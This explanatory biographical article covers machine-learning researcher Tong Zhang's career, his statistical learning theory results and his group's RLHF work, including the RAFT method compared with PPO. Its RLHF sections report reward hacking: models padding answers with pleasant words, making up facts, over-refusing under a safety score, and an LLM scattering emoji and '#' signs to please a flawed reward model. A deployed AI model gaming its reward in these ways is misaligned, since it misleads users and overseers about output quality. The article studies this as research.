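# Tong Zhang: from statistical learning theory to the alignment of language models

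## Who is Tong Zhang, and where has he worked?

Tong Zhang (张潼) is a machine learning researcher and a professor of computer science at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC). The Illinois Department of Statistics page *Tong Zhang* also lists him as a professor of statistics. He became known for his work in statistical learning theory, and since 2023 his group has published steadily on how to train language models from human preferences. Before Illinois he worked for IBM, Yahoo, Baidu, Tencent and Google, and taught at Rutgers University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). The list of interests on his web page starts with machine learning theory and ends with "foundation-model alignment and reasoning".

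### The terms

Statistical learning theory is the mathematics of how well a rule learned from a finite sample will do on new data. To build a spam filter, for example, an engineer fixes a set of candidate rules, collects a few thousand labelled emails, and has an algorithm pick the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on them. That rule will probably do better on those emails than on new ones, because the algorithm chose it to fit them. The theory puts limits on this gap. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give the standard statement of the problem, which defines regret as the chosen rule's expected error on new data minus that of the best rule in the set. If the new data come from the same source as the sample, a rule with a small training error will also have a small regret.

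A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), which lets it write text. In its papers, Zhang's group uses "alignment" to mean training such a model so that its outputs fit human preferences and values. Other researchers often use the word more broadly, for the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intended.

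The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Gibbs Sampling from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which Zhang co-wrote, describes three steps, starting with a model already trained on general text. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training on examples of good responses. Next, people choose which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer, and a second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any response. In the last step, the LLM writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the LLM to make high-scoring responses more likely. Early RLHF systems used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this last step. The "policy" is the LLM, seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

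The last step needs a limit because the reward model only approximates human judgement. An LLM trained only to raise its score will learn to exploit the reward model's errors, which is called reward hacking. Xiong and colleagues mention models that repeat pleasant but useless words, or make up facts, to get a higher score; a model trained only on a safety score would tend to refuse every question. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score. The penalty grows with the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it had after SFT. PPO also requires a lot of computing resources. Besides the LLM in training, the computer has to hold the reward model, a frozen copy of the starting model and a fourth network that estimates future reward, and each may be as large as the LLM.

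### Stanford to Rutgers

Zhang earned a BA in mathematics and computer science at Cornell, then a master's degree and a PhD in computer science at Stanford. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry, *Tong Zhang*, lists his 1999 doctoral thesis as *Methods for Computational and Statistical Estimation With Applications*. His adviser was Gene Golub, a leading authority on linear algebra. According to the Grainger College of Engineering's *Gene H. Golub*, he pioneered the use of the singular value decomposition, a way of breaking a matrix into simple parts, for hard computational problems. So Zhang's training was in numerical computing as much as in statistics. In Synced's 2017 *Interview with Tencent AI Lab*, Zhang described his subject at Stanford as data computation and said he then went to IBM to work on machine learning and natural language.

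At IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center, north of New York City, he worked on processing text by computer. The publications listed in Webis' *Tong Zhang* include two from 2004, one on sorting documents into categories and one on finding the most important names in a text. Another is about IBM's entry in the genomics track of TREC 2005, an annual evaluation of search systems. This paper is the best evidence for how long he stayed, since his years at IBM and Yahoo are undated in the biographies. At Yahoo's New York laboratory, he worked on text and data analysis at various scales. A 2007 paper with Broder, Gabrilovich and others at SIGIR, the main conference on information retrieval, probably belongs to this period.

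Sources disagree about Zhang's rank at Yahoo and Baidu, and the more modest titles are safer. Geng (2019) writes in *Tencent AI Lab Director Leaves* that he "directed Yahoo Research and Baidu Research". Zhang lists his Yahoo job as research scientist. *张潼*, a Chinese-language biography on the website of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, describes him as a principal scientist at Yahoo and deputy head of Baidu's research institute.

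After Yahoo, Zhang returned to academia as a tenured professor at Rutgers, the state university of New Jersey. His entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Tong Zhang 0001*, places him in the Department of Statistics. There he turned to fundamental questions in statistical machine learning. He also led several big-data projects funded by the US National Science Foundation and sat on a National Academy of Sciences expert committee on big data. *Welcome to Dong Dai's Home Page*, a doctoral candidate's page from October 2012, names Zhang as adviser, which places him at Rutgers at that date. In 2010, two years before deep neural networks took over the ImageNet competition, a contest in labelling photographs, he and Kai Yu of NEC's laboratory won its first round with a series of image-recognition models with few layers, based on principles from statistical learning theory.

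### Baidu and Tencent

Baidu, the Chinese search company, hired Zhang to run its Big Data Lab and made him deputy head of its research institute. It is unclear whether he went straight from there to Tencent. A Reuters report, published by Fortune as *Chinese Social Media Giant Tencent Steps Up Its A.I. Push* (2017), said Tencent had poached "Baidu's former big data director". Poaching suggests a direct move, but "former" suggests he had already left Baidu. Synced introduced him the same spring as a former Rutgers professor. He may have gone back to Rutgers in between, or held both posts for a time.

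Tencent, the Shenzhen company that owns the WeChat messaging app and a large games business, began planning an AI laboratory in 2015 and quietly opened it in April 2016. According to Geng, Zhang became its executive director on 23 February 2017. Tencent announced the appointment on 23 March, at the lab's first academic conference, one day after news broke that Andrew Ng, Baidu's chief scientist, had resigned. Zhang seems to be the first director whom Tencent presented to the public, but he cannot literally be the lab's founding director, as some biographies call him, because the lab was ten months old when he arrived.

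The lab then had about 50 researchers and 200 engineers, and worked on computer vision, speech recognition, natural language processing and machine learning. According to SCMP's *Tencent names Zhang Tong head of its artificial intelligence lab*, Zhang was to lead the scientists in research across these fields and the engineers in moving the results into Tencent's games, social media, content and online tools. Xing Yao, the Tencent vice president who spoke to Synced with Zhang, compared the arrangement to combining Facebook's basic research group and its applied machine learning group. He thought this was better than having separate departments, as other companies did.

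Yao also said that Zhang was leading a team on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial which actions bring reward, and that he directed work on multi-layer and generative models. This was six years before his group's first work on RLHF. The lab's best-known result at the time was Jueyi, a program that plays the board game Go. Jueyi had won the tenth UEC Cup, a tournament for Go programs, before Tencent announced Zhang's appointment, so little of the credit can go to him. Yongsheng Liu, who led the Jueyi team, said that the program's main structure followed the January 2016 *Nature* paper on DeepMind's AlphaGo, with some advances of its own.

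In May 2017 Tencent said it would open a second laboratory in Seattle, with a planned staff of around 20. Its head was Dong Yu, a speech recognition researcher from Microsoft. Tencent had made him Zhang's deputy, and he also took charge of research on speech and language understanding. Jill Shen, a reporter at the technology site TechNode, put the staff of the whole lab at over 250 by the end of 2018, but this may just repeat the 2017 figure, which was the same. Company executives had told the press that the lab did not use KPIs, the numerical targets by which firms judge their staff.

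Zhang left Tencent on 31 December 2018, after 22 months. A Tencent spokesperson confirmed to Shen that he was returning to academia and gave no reason. Zhengyou Zhang, the head of Tencent's robotics laboratory, took over.

### Hong Kong, with a post at Google

Zhang moved to HKUST, which introduced him in March 2019 as a professor of mathematics. Chinese reports had said he would head its computer science department, but the biography on Sinovation's site lists him as teaching in both departments but not as head of either.

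That introduction was for a new laboratory. On 20 March 2019, HKUST's School of Science signed a memorandum of understanding with Sinovation Ventures, founded by Kai-Fu Lee, the former head of Google in China, to set up a Computer Perception and Intelligent Control Lab with Zhang in charge of its research. The HKUST School of Science (2019) described the lab's subject as the theory and algorithms of machine learning, together with AI techniques for autonomous systems. The partners wanted to find real-life problems worth researching and bring the results back to industry. Tencent had asked Zhang to do something similar, but with the company's scientists rather than a university. Li (2019), in *Former Tencent AI Chief to Head New Sinovation-Backed Hong Kong Lab*, reports that Zhang also joined Sinovation as a research partner, while the firm's own site lists him as a technical adviser. The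 memorandum recorded an intention, and the announcement gave no budget or headcount to indicate the lab's planned size.

Google is the only employer on Zhang's page that most accounts of his career leave out. He gives no dates for the job, but his papers help date it. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2021), from October 2021, lists his affiliations as "Google Research and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology". The February 2022 paper with Alekh Agarwal and *VOQL* (Agarwal, Jin and Zhang, 2022), from December 2022, both list the same two affiliations and a google.com address for Zhang. He therefore held the Google post alongside his professorship for at least fourteen months.

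All three papers are theoretical. Two are about how a learner should explore when it sees rewards only for the actions it takes, and the third is about how to train a model for data that differ from its training sample. Zhang was also supervising doctoral students in Hong Kong in those years. Xinwei Shen finished in 2022 and Hanze Dong in 2023, and Dong is a lead author on the RLHF paper from that December.

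### Illinois

Zhang dates his UIUC professorship from 2024, while other accounts give 2023. Adams (2023) wrote in *Computer Science welcomes 17 new faculty members*, a university announcement of 27 September, that he would arrive that December, and the version of the paper by Xiong and colleagues dated 18 December 2023 already lists him at Illinois. The Grainger College of Engineering's *Introducing Grainger Engineering's accomplished new faculty* (2024) includes him among the college's arrivals for spring and fall 2024. He most likely took up the post in December 2023 and started with the spring 2024 semester.

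His teaching since then and his recent papers cover both halves of his career. He has taught courses on deep learning theory and on algorithms for LLMs. His 2026 publications include a theoretical paper on why models that fit their training data perfectly can be easy to fool, and an applied one that uses reinforcement learning to help a model answer questions when some of the documents it is given are irrelevant. Research topics for students in his group, ScaleML, include reasoning and planning in AI agents.

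### Honours

Zhang is a fellow of the American Statistical Association (ASA), the Institute of Mathematical Statistics (IMS) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Geng listed only the ASA and IMS fellowships in January 2019, and the Illinois announcement of September 2023 also listed the IEEE one, so he probably became an IEEE fellow during his Hong Kong years. He has served on the editorial boards of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, *Machine Learning* and the IEEE's journal on pattern analysis, and as a chair or area chair at the conferences NIPS (now NeurIPS), ICML and COLT.

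Two recent prizes are for work on language models. The first came in June 2024, when NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, named *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) an outstanding paper. In *Tong Zhang*, the Siebel School credits the paper to two Illinois professors and three of their students. The paper's three joint first authors, Hanning Zhang, Shizhe Diao and Yong Lin, were at HKUST.

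R-Tuning trains a model to express uncertainty when it lacks the facts to answer a question. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to answer every question, and so to guess when it lacks the facts. R-Tuning first runs the model on all the questions in a training set and sorts them by whether it answered correctly. It then fine-tunes the model on the correct answers, each followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong.

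To test R-Tuning, Zhang and colleagues used a score that is high when the answers a model is most confident about are correct. With Meta's LLaMA-13B, on exam questions from subjects included in its training, R-Tuning scored 68.9 against 51.9 for ordinary fine-tuning. Two smaller models gained less than a point on the same test, and in one of the tests on unfamiliar subjects ordinary fine-tuning scored higher, 78.1 to 74.6. Training on five datasets at once also improved the score on a sixth that was not used in training, which is better evidence that the models had learned a general ability to recognize what they can't answer. The paper's reported gains in accuracy deserve less weight, because they count only the questions the R-Tuning models did not decline, while the ordinarily fine-tuned models had to answer them all.

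The second prize was an outstanding paper award at the EMNLP conference in November 2025. Zhang, his Illinois colleague Han Zhao and six students won it for MiCRo, a method for learning preferences that differ from person to person.

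## What did he contribute to learning theory before language models?

Zhang's list of papers, *Publications*, goes back to 2000. In many of these papers, he took a method that people already used and worked out when it finds the right answer and how fast. This section covers four of these results because they explain his reputation and his later work on language models uses the same tools.

### Why a substitute loss works

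Finding the spam filter that makes the fewest mistakes on a sample of emails is NP-hard for most sets of rules, which in practice makes it infeasible on large problems. The number of mistakes changes only when an email crosses from one side of the rule to the other, so between these changes it gives no indication of which way to adjust the rule. Practitioners therefore minimize a substitute loss, a convex (bowl-shaped) function that is easy to descend. Support vector machines (SVMs) and boosting, two of the most successful classification methods of the time, both do this. Most researchers regarded the substitution as a computational shortcut. Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, analyzed how it affects classification accuracy.

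Suppose each case has features x and a label y, either +1 or −1. A classifier gives the case a score f(x) and predicts +1 if the score is zero or more. Write η for the probability that a case with features x is positive. Predicting +1 whenever η is above 0.5, and −1 otherwise, gives the lowest possible error rate, L*, which is the target. A substitute loss is safe if the score that minimizes its expected value always falls on the correct side of zero.

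When η = 0.7, the average logistic loss of a score f is 0.7·ln(1 + e^(−f)) + 0.3·ln(1 + e^f), which is lowest at f = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The average squared loss is 0.7(1 − f)² + 0.3(1 + f)², which is lowest at f = 0.4. The scores differ, but both are positive, so both give the best prediction.

Real algorithms only get close to the minimum, and for that Zhang needed a bound. Let L(f) be the error rate of the rule and ΔQ(f) its excess substitute loss, meaning its average loss minus the lowest possible. Then

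L(f) ≤ L* + 2c · ΔQ(f)^(1/s)

where c and s depend only on the choice of loss. The theorem has two conditions. The minimizing score must be positive whenever η is above 0.5, and |0.5 − η|^s must be at most c^s times the excess loss from giving the case a score of zero. In other words, sitting on the fence has to cost more when the case is clearer. The proof rests on convexity: a score on the wrong side of zero costs at least as much as zero itself, so every avoidable mistake adds a known minimum to ΔQ.

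| Substitute loss | Formula, with v = y·f(x) | Best score at η = 0.7 | c, s | Excess error is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | (1 − v)² | 0.4 | 0.5, 2 | √ΔQ |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−v)) | 0.85 | 1/√2, 2 | √(2ΔQ) |
| Exponential (boosting) | e^(−v) | 0.42 | 1/√2, 2 | √(2ΔQ) |
| Hinge (SVM) | max(1 − v, 0) | 1 | 0.5, 1 | ΔQ |

With an excess loss of 0.01, the bound allows 10 percentage points of extra error for squared loss, 14 for logistic loss and 1 for the SVM. The losses are on different scales, so the smaller figure doesn't make the SVM the best choice. The SVM's ideal score is 1 both for a case with η = 0.7 and for one with η = 0.95, so the score reveals little about how confident the prediction should be. Squared and logistic scores convert back into probabilities. For example, a squared-loss score of 0.4 gives (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7. Logistic loss, however, needs scores of very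 large magnitude to express probabilities near 0 or 1. Zhang used the analysis to design a modified Huber loss that gives usable probabilities and penalizes badly misclassified cases only in proportion to how wrong they are.

The bound is of little use if no rule in the set comes close to the ideal score, because ΔQ then stays large however much data there is. Zhang showed that for some kernel methods, a family that includes SVMs, the set can be rich enough for the error rate to approach L* as the sample grows, whatever the source of the data. Ingo Steinwart independently proved a similar result for SVMs, though without convergence rates, and Gábor Lugosi and Nicolas Vayatis were doing related work on boosting. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) then gave a more general bound, which requires only that the minimizing score have the right sign.

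### Choosing a distribution over models

*From ε-entropy to KL-entropy* (Zhang, 2006) addresses how to estimate the whole probability distribution behind the data, a harder task than classification, which needs only the sign of a score. The usual approach is to pick one model from a set, and the larger the set, the greater the risk that a bad model fits the data by chance. To measure the size of an infinite set, statisticians choose a finite grid of N models so that every model in the set is within a distance ε of one in the grid. The logarithm of N is the ε-entropy. But the grid treats all parts of the set alike and is usually impractical to compute with.

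Zhang's alternative was to choose a probability distribution w over the models and draw one from it. Before seeing any data, the analyst fixes a prior distribution π. The algorithm then picks the w that minimizes

(average over w of −Σ ln p(Xᵢ|θ)) + λ · KL(w‖π)

Here θ labels a model and p(Xᵢ|θ) is the probability it gives to observation i. The first part is small when w gives more weight to models that make the observations probable. The second is a penalty for moving away from the prior, and λ scales it. If the prior is uniform over N models and w puts all its weight on one of them, the KL divergence is exactly ln N, the same as the ε-entropy of the grid. An uneven prior penalizes the choice of some models less than others, which a grid can't do.

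When λ is above 1, the expected distance between the true distribution q and the model drawn is at most

λ/(λ − 1) · min over w of [ average KL(q‖p_θ) + (λ/n) · KL(w‖π) ]

where n is the number of observations and the distance is a Rényi divergence, a close relative of KL divergence. The expression in brackets is the best compromise available to someone who already knows q. So an algorithm that sees only a sample does as well as that person, up to a constant factor. With 1,000 equally likely models, one of them true, λ = 2 and 10,000 observations, the bound is 4·ln(1,000)/10,000, or about 0.003. A million models would only double it.

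If w can be any distribution, the minimizer is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood of the data to the power 1/λ. Setting λ = 1 gives Bayes' rule, the standard recipe for updating beliefs, but the simple bound fails there. In Zhang's counterexample, the true distribution is uniform over a huge number of points and has a prior probability of one quarter. The other three quarters are split among 2ⁿ wrong distributions, each uniform over a random half of the points. Each wrong distribution has a chance of about 1 in 2ⁿ of covering all n observations, so there is a good chance that at least one does. That one fits the data 2ⁿ times better than the true distribution, which is just enough to outweigh its tiny prior. With λ = 1, a method that picks the single best model is therefore wrong at least 39% of the time, however large n is. With λ above 1, the penalty for the wrong distributions'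 small priors eventually exceeds their advantage in fit. The counterexample is contrived, and Zhang also showed that λ = 1 works under mild conditions on the prior.

### Learning from the actions you take

Both theorems take the sample as given. A company that places ads on web pages has to create its own sample by choosing which ads to show, and it never finds out how the others would have done. Motivated by this case, Langford and Zhang studied the contextual bandit in their 2007 paper *The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits*. In each round, the learner sees a context (the page), picks one of k actions (the ads) and learns only that action's reward. The older multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, has no context. RLHF has the same structure as the contextual bandit, with the prompt as the context and the response as the action.

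The learner has m rules, each of which assigns an action to every context. Its regret after T rounds is the expected total reward of the best rule minus the learner's own total reward. To find the best rule, the learner must explore by trying actions that may be poor, but each round of exploring reduces its total reward.

Epoch-greedy divides time into epochs. Each epoch starts with one round of exploration, in which the learner picks one of k actions at random. The learner then finds the rule with the highest estimated reward on all the exploration rounds so far, and follows it for the rest of the epoch. In each round, the learner sees only the reward for the action it picked. To estimate a rule's reward, it credits the rule with k times the observed reward when the rule agrees with the random action, and with nothing otherwise. A rule agrees with the random action one time in k, so the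 estimate is right on average. The learner doesn't learn from the rewards in the other rounds, because its earlier choices have biased them.

The epochs get longer as the estimates improve. After ℓ explorations, the chosen rule falls short of the best one by roughly √(k·ln m/ℓ) per round, so the learner can follow it for about √(ℓ/(k·ln m)) rounds before the loss adds up to that of one exploration. Summing over the epochs gives a regret of order T^(2/3)·(k·ln m)^(1/3), so the learner needs eight times as many rounds to halve the average regret per round.

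An older algorithm, Exp4, needs only four times as many, since its regret grows with the square root of T. It also works when the contexts and rewards don't come from a fixed source, which epoch-greedy's guarantee requires. But Exp4 must track every rule separately, which is impossible for large sets. Epoch-greedy can use any standard learning algorithm to search the rules. If one rule is better than all the others by a clear margin, a version of epoch-greedy has regret that grows only with the logarithm of T. Langford and Zhang left open whether one algorithm could have the strengths of both.

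Thompson sampling, an exploration method that dates from 1933, keeps a probability distribution over models of the reward. In each round, the learner draws one model, takes the action with the highest predicted reward and updates the distribution with the result. The method does well in practice, but Zhang found a simple case where it explores too little. There are two actions and N models, all equally likely at the start. Every model predicts a reward of 0.5 for action 1. For action 2, the true model predicts 1, while the others predict 0.4 or less. If N is large, the learner almost always draws a false model, takes action 1 and receives about 0.5, as every model predicted, so it learns nothing. With 1,000 models, there is a 37% chance that after 1,000 rounds it has never tried action 2.

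His remedy, Feel-Good Thompson Sampling, published in 2022, gives extra weight to models whose highest predicted reward is large in the contexts seen so far. In the example, the highest predicted reward is 1 under the true model and only 0.5 under the others, so the true model gains weight relative to them in every round, even while the learner is still taking action 1. With a bonus of size 1/√T, the learner settles on action 2 after about √T rounds.

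The proof writes each round's regret as the amount by which the sampled model overestimates the reward of the action taken, minus the amount by which its highest predicted reward exceeds the highest true reward. Fitting the data limits the overestimate, and the bonus keeps the highest predicted reward from being too low. For k actions, N models and T rounds, the regret is of order √(kT·ln N), which no algorithm can improve on in the worst case. When rewards are a linear function of d features, the regret grows in proportion to d, compared with d^1.5 in earlier bounds for plain Thompson sampling.

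Zhang also showed that plain Thompson sampling needs no bonus if the prior is correct and only the regret averaged over that prior matters. The bonus protects against the case where the true model has low probability under the prior.

The theory also assumes that the learner can draw models from exactly the right distribution. In *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits*, Anand and Liaw (2025) instead tested the method with approximate sampling on eleven real and synthetic benchmarks. It generally beat plain Thompson sampling on linear and logistic problems but tended to do worse, sometimes much worse, with neural networks. Larger bonuses helped when the sampling was accurate and hurt when it was noisy. So the theoretical advantage doesn't seem to carry over to neural networks, at least with current samplers.

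### Optimization and applications

Zhang also worked on the algorithms that do the minimizing. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts a model after looking at one or a few randomly chosen examples instead of the whole dataset. At ICML 2004 he presented convergence rates for SGD on linear models, along with tests on text data. SGD progresses quickly at first, but the randomness of its steps slows it down near the optimum. Shalev-Shwartz and Zhang (2012), in *Stochastic Dual Coordinate Ascent Methods for Regularized Loss Minimization*, analysed an alternative that gives every training example its own variable and, at each step, picks one example at random and sets its variable to the best value. To cut the remaining error tenfold, SGD needs about ten times as many steps, while dual coordinate ascent needs only a fixed number more if the loss is smooth. It also provides a running upper limit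 on the remaining error, so the user knows when to stop. SGD can still be faster over the first few passes through the data, and Shalev-Shwartz and Zhang suggested using a version of it for the first pass. Johnson and Zhang (2013), in *Accelerating Stochastic Gradient Descent using Predictive Variance Reduction*, reached the same fast rate by correcting each random step with a full gradient that is computed occasionally. Their method doesn't need to store a gradient for every example, which makes it easier to use on neural networks.

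Besides the text-processing papers from his IBM years, his applied work includes a method for learning with decision trees and several studies of how influenza viruses change. The best-known application is the 2010 ImageNet entry with Kai Yu's group at NEC. Three papers from 2009 and 2010, beginning with *Nonlinear Learning using Local Coordinate Coding*, develop the approach behind it, which describes each data point by its position relative to a few nearby reference points. A linear rule, which takes little computation to train, can then follow a curved boundary in the original data.

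### Theory and practice

In 2023 Cambridge University Press published Zhang's textbook on the theory, *Mathematical Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms*. By then, the theory explained the most successful systems poorly. Zhang had discussed this problem in a 2017 interview with Synced. He said that theory had mainly guided practice in the days of "shallow" models, and gave the ImageNet entry as an example of combining the two. Deep learning had advanced faster than its theory, but he didn't think the gap should hold practitioners back. He thought fast progress was good and made theorists consider what they could contribute to more complex models. He expected more theoretical work on deep learning, which might in time help practice as it had before. The article's headline quotation, "Theory basics are the most important", may not be his. A caption credits it to Zhang, but the text attributes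 it to Tencent's Xing Yao.

His account of the earlier period is a little oversimplified. SVMs and boosting already worked well when he wrote the 2004 paper, and he presented their success as not fully explained by existing theory.

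## How did his lab turn to aligning language models?

Zhang's group started working on alignment in the spring of 2023. *Publications* lists eleven papers for 2022 and, judging by the titles, none is about language models. Four are on reinforcement learning, and most of the rest are on optimization, sampling, or models that keep working when the data change. In April 2023 the group posted RAFT, a method that trains a language model on its own best answers. The same spring it released LMFlow, a free toolkit for fine-tuning. That September it released a study of the alignment tax, the loss of other abilities that alignment training can cause.

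Zhang had worked on text since his IBM years and co-wrote papers on pre-trained language models in 2020 and 2021, but training such models on human preferences was new to him. He also continued to work on theory, and his publication lists for 2023 and 2024 include about a dozen papers on the theory of reinforcement learning.

The lead authors were students. Hanze Dong and Wei Xiong share first authorship on the RAFT paper, and Shizhe Diao, Rui Pan and Dong share it on the LMFlow paper. Some of them also worked on theory at the time. HKUST's page for Xiong, for example, lists RAFT next to papers on bandits and decision making.

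Zhang does not seem to have explained the change in public, but the timing suggests that new language models prompted it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to LLaMA, whose smallest version a university group could afford to train. The closest to a first-hand account comes from a student, Xiong, who writes on his homepage that recent breakthroughs in LLMs "further sparked my passion" for building agents on top of them. His long-term goal is to build agents that adapt their decisions to the situation, which is close to the subject of the bandit papers.

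Several of these students now work at AI companies. According to ScaleML Lab, Xiong is at OpenAI, Dong and Jipeng Zhang are at Microsoft Research, Diao is at NVIDIA, and Yong Lin, who co-led the alignment tax study, is at Thinking Machines Lab. Another former member, Ziqi Wang, is at Anthropic. Pan is still a doctoral student in the group. Many earlier alumni became professors, including Daniel Hsu at Columbia and Matus Telgarsky at New York University.

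### LMFlow

By early 2023 anyone could download a range of pre-trained models, but Diao, Pan and colleagues (2023) saw no public toolkit that made it easy to fine-tune and run them, so they built one, described in *LMFlow*. The toolkit takes a model through up to four stages: further training on text from a field such as medicine, training on a particular task, SFT on instructions, and RLHF, for which it offers RAFT. In *The Vision of LMFlow*, posted on GitHub under the username shizhediao, Diao said the team wanted an "open and democratic" platform where people could share their trained models. The group called its own chat models Robin, partly after Robin Hood.

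Diao and colleagues reported that a single consumer graphics card could train a medical model "comparable to ChatGPT" in five hours. Their 7-billion-parameter medical model averaged 56.5% on three tests, against 55.2% for ChatGPT, but two of the tests came from the same datasets as its training questions. On the third, which uses questions from the US medical licensing exam, it scored 44.5% and ChatGPT scored 57.0%. The toolkit won the best demo award at NAACL in 2024, according to Dong's homepage, *Hanze Dong*.

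### How RAFT works

Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) replaces the reinforcement learning step of RLHF with repeated fine-tuning. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, give practical reasons for this. PPO learns by trial and error, is less stable than supervised learning and takes up a lot of memory. SFT is stable, but good responses are expensive to collect, and no fixed collection can cover the enormous number of responses an LLM might have to give. With RAFT, the model writes its own training examples:

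1. The current model writes K responses to each prompt in a batch. In the main experiments a batch had 2,048 prompts, and K was 8, 16 or 32.
2. The reward model scores all the responses, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one for each prompt.
3. The model trains on these responses, just as in SFT. The cycle then starts again with new prompts and continues until the average reward stops rising.

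Suppose K = 4 and the responses to a prompt score −0.2, 0.5, 1.1 and 0.3. RAFT keeps the third and discards the others. It would still keep the third if every score were multiplied by ten or increased by 100. This is useful because a reward model learns only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so the absolute level of its scores is arbitrary. PPO uses the scores themselves to decide how far to adjust the model, so engineers have to rescale them carefully. When Dong and colleagues added random errors to the scores, PPO learned more slowly and ended with a lower true reward, while RAFT stayed fairly stable. The scale does matter when RAFT is used with its optional KL penalty, since a fixed penalty has less effect when the scores are larger.

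RAFT saves memory by doing its steps separately, while PPO usually needs all four of its models in memory at once. With RAFT, the computer can save all the LLM's responses as text, unload the LLM, load the reward model to score the responses, and then reload the LLM for training. Any machine that can fine-tune a model can therefore also align it with RAFT. On the group's eight 48-gigabyte graphics cards, PPO ran out of memory with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, so the comparison used a 3-billion-parameter one.

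A larger K gives the model better examples, but the returns diminish quickly. If all rewards lie within a range of width B, the best of K responses beats an average response by at most B·√(ln K / 2) in expectation. The logarithm appears because unusually good responses are rare, and each further improvement takes several times as many attempts. Going from 8 responses to 32 quadruples the number the model must generate but raises the limit by only 29%. In one set of runs, the final reward was 2.180 with K = 8, 2.251 with K = 16 and 2.329 with K = 32. This is why RAFT works in rounds. Each round starts from a better model, so there is less need for a huge K.

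### The test against PPO

Dong and colleagues tested RAFT on LLaMA-7B with HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of about 112,000 training prompts, each with two responses and a label showing which one people preferred. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses, then continued with either PPO or RAFT. Perplexity in the table is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the preferred responses in held-out data, so lower is better.

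| Model | Mean reward | Perplexity | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | −0.435 | 4.781 | 119.9 |
| After SFT | 0.772 | 3.781 | 145.4 |
| PPO, KL penalty 0.1 | 2.077 | 4.156 | 127.8 |
| PPO, KL penalty 0.05 | about 2.16 | 4.469 | 125.0 |
| RAFT, K = 8 | 2.143 | 3.921 | 146.1 |
| RAFT, K = 32 | 2.294 | 4.031 | 156.2 |

In the main comparison, RAFT scored 2.294 and PPO scored 2.077, both above the 1.873 average for the responses that people had preferred in the dataset. But the score comes from the same reward model that both methods used for training, so a higher score may only mean that training exploited more of the reward model's errors. The comparison was also uneven, because RAFT trained all of the language model's weights, while memory limits restricted PPO to training low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the model. The PPO run with the weaker penalty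 slightly outscored RAFT with K = 8, though its perplexity was much worse.

The human judgements are better evidence, since they don't depend on the reward model. Seven people compared responses to 100 prompts without knowing which model had written them. RAFT with K = 32 won 66 comparisons against the first PPO model, lost 14 and tied 20. Against the second PPO model it won 44, lost 32 and tied 24, a margin that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4, judging the same pairs, preferred RAFT by about two to one in both cases. RAFT's responses were longer, which may have helped it with both the human judges and GPT-4. The results are good evidence that RAFT could match PPO with less memory, but weaker evidence that it was better. RAFT was also somewhat faster, taking about 7 hours with K = 32, compared with 8.7 for the fastest PPO run.

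RAFT did not solve reward hacking. In an early version of the experiment, the reward model mistakenly favoured responses containing emoji and the # sign, and the LLM soon began putting them in random places. The researchers noticed because the selected responses became less varied, and they fixed the problem by filtering those responses. RAFT makes such problems easier to spot, since one can read the training examples before the model learns from them, but less obvious errors are harder to catch. In another test, the group trained models against two weaker reward models and used the original 3-billion-parameter reward model to estimate the true reward. With both RAFT and PPO, this estimate rose at first and then fell, while the score from the weaker reward model held steady or kept rising. With the weakest reward model, RAFT reached a higher peak than PPO but then dropped sharply. Dong and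 colleagues recommended stopping training early.

### Rejection sampling after RAFT

Other researchers usually call this approach rejection sampling. RAFT was an early version for RLHF but did not originate the idea. OpenAI had used best-of-K selection in 2021 to choose a model's final answers, and another group published a similar training method, RRHF, in the same month as RAFT.

Meta used rejection sampling on a large scale soon afterwards. According to its report *Llama 2* (2023), Meta used only rejection sampling up to the fourth version of the chat model, and after that applied PPO on top. It sampled only from the largest, 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller ones on the responses it selected. Dong and colleagues had already tried this on a small scale. Training a 2.7-billion-parameter model on responses from LLaMA-7B raised its reward from −1.23 to 0.739, compared with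 0.210 when it was trained on its own responses. A year later, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta was typically sampling 10 to 30 responses per prompt and keeping the one its reward model scored highest.

On his homepage, Xiong describes the group's algorithms as "crucial components" of the frameworks that projects such as LLaMA and Qwen adopted. The methods are alike, but that doesn't prove Meta took them from RAFT. The Llama 3 report cites earlier work by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic for the procedure.

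In 2025 the group tested RAFT again, on mathematics. By then, reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 had popularized a newer algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Like RAFT, it samples several answers to each problem, but it also learns from the wrong ones. It subtracts the average reward for the problem from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. Answers with a positive result become more likely, and those with a negative result less likely. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked how much of GRPO's success came from weighting answers this way.

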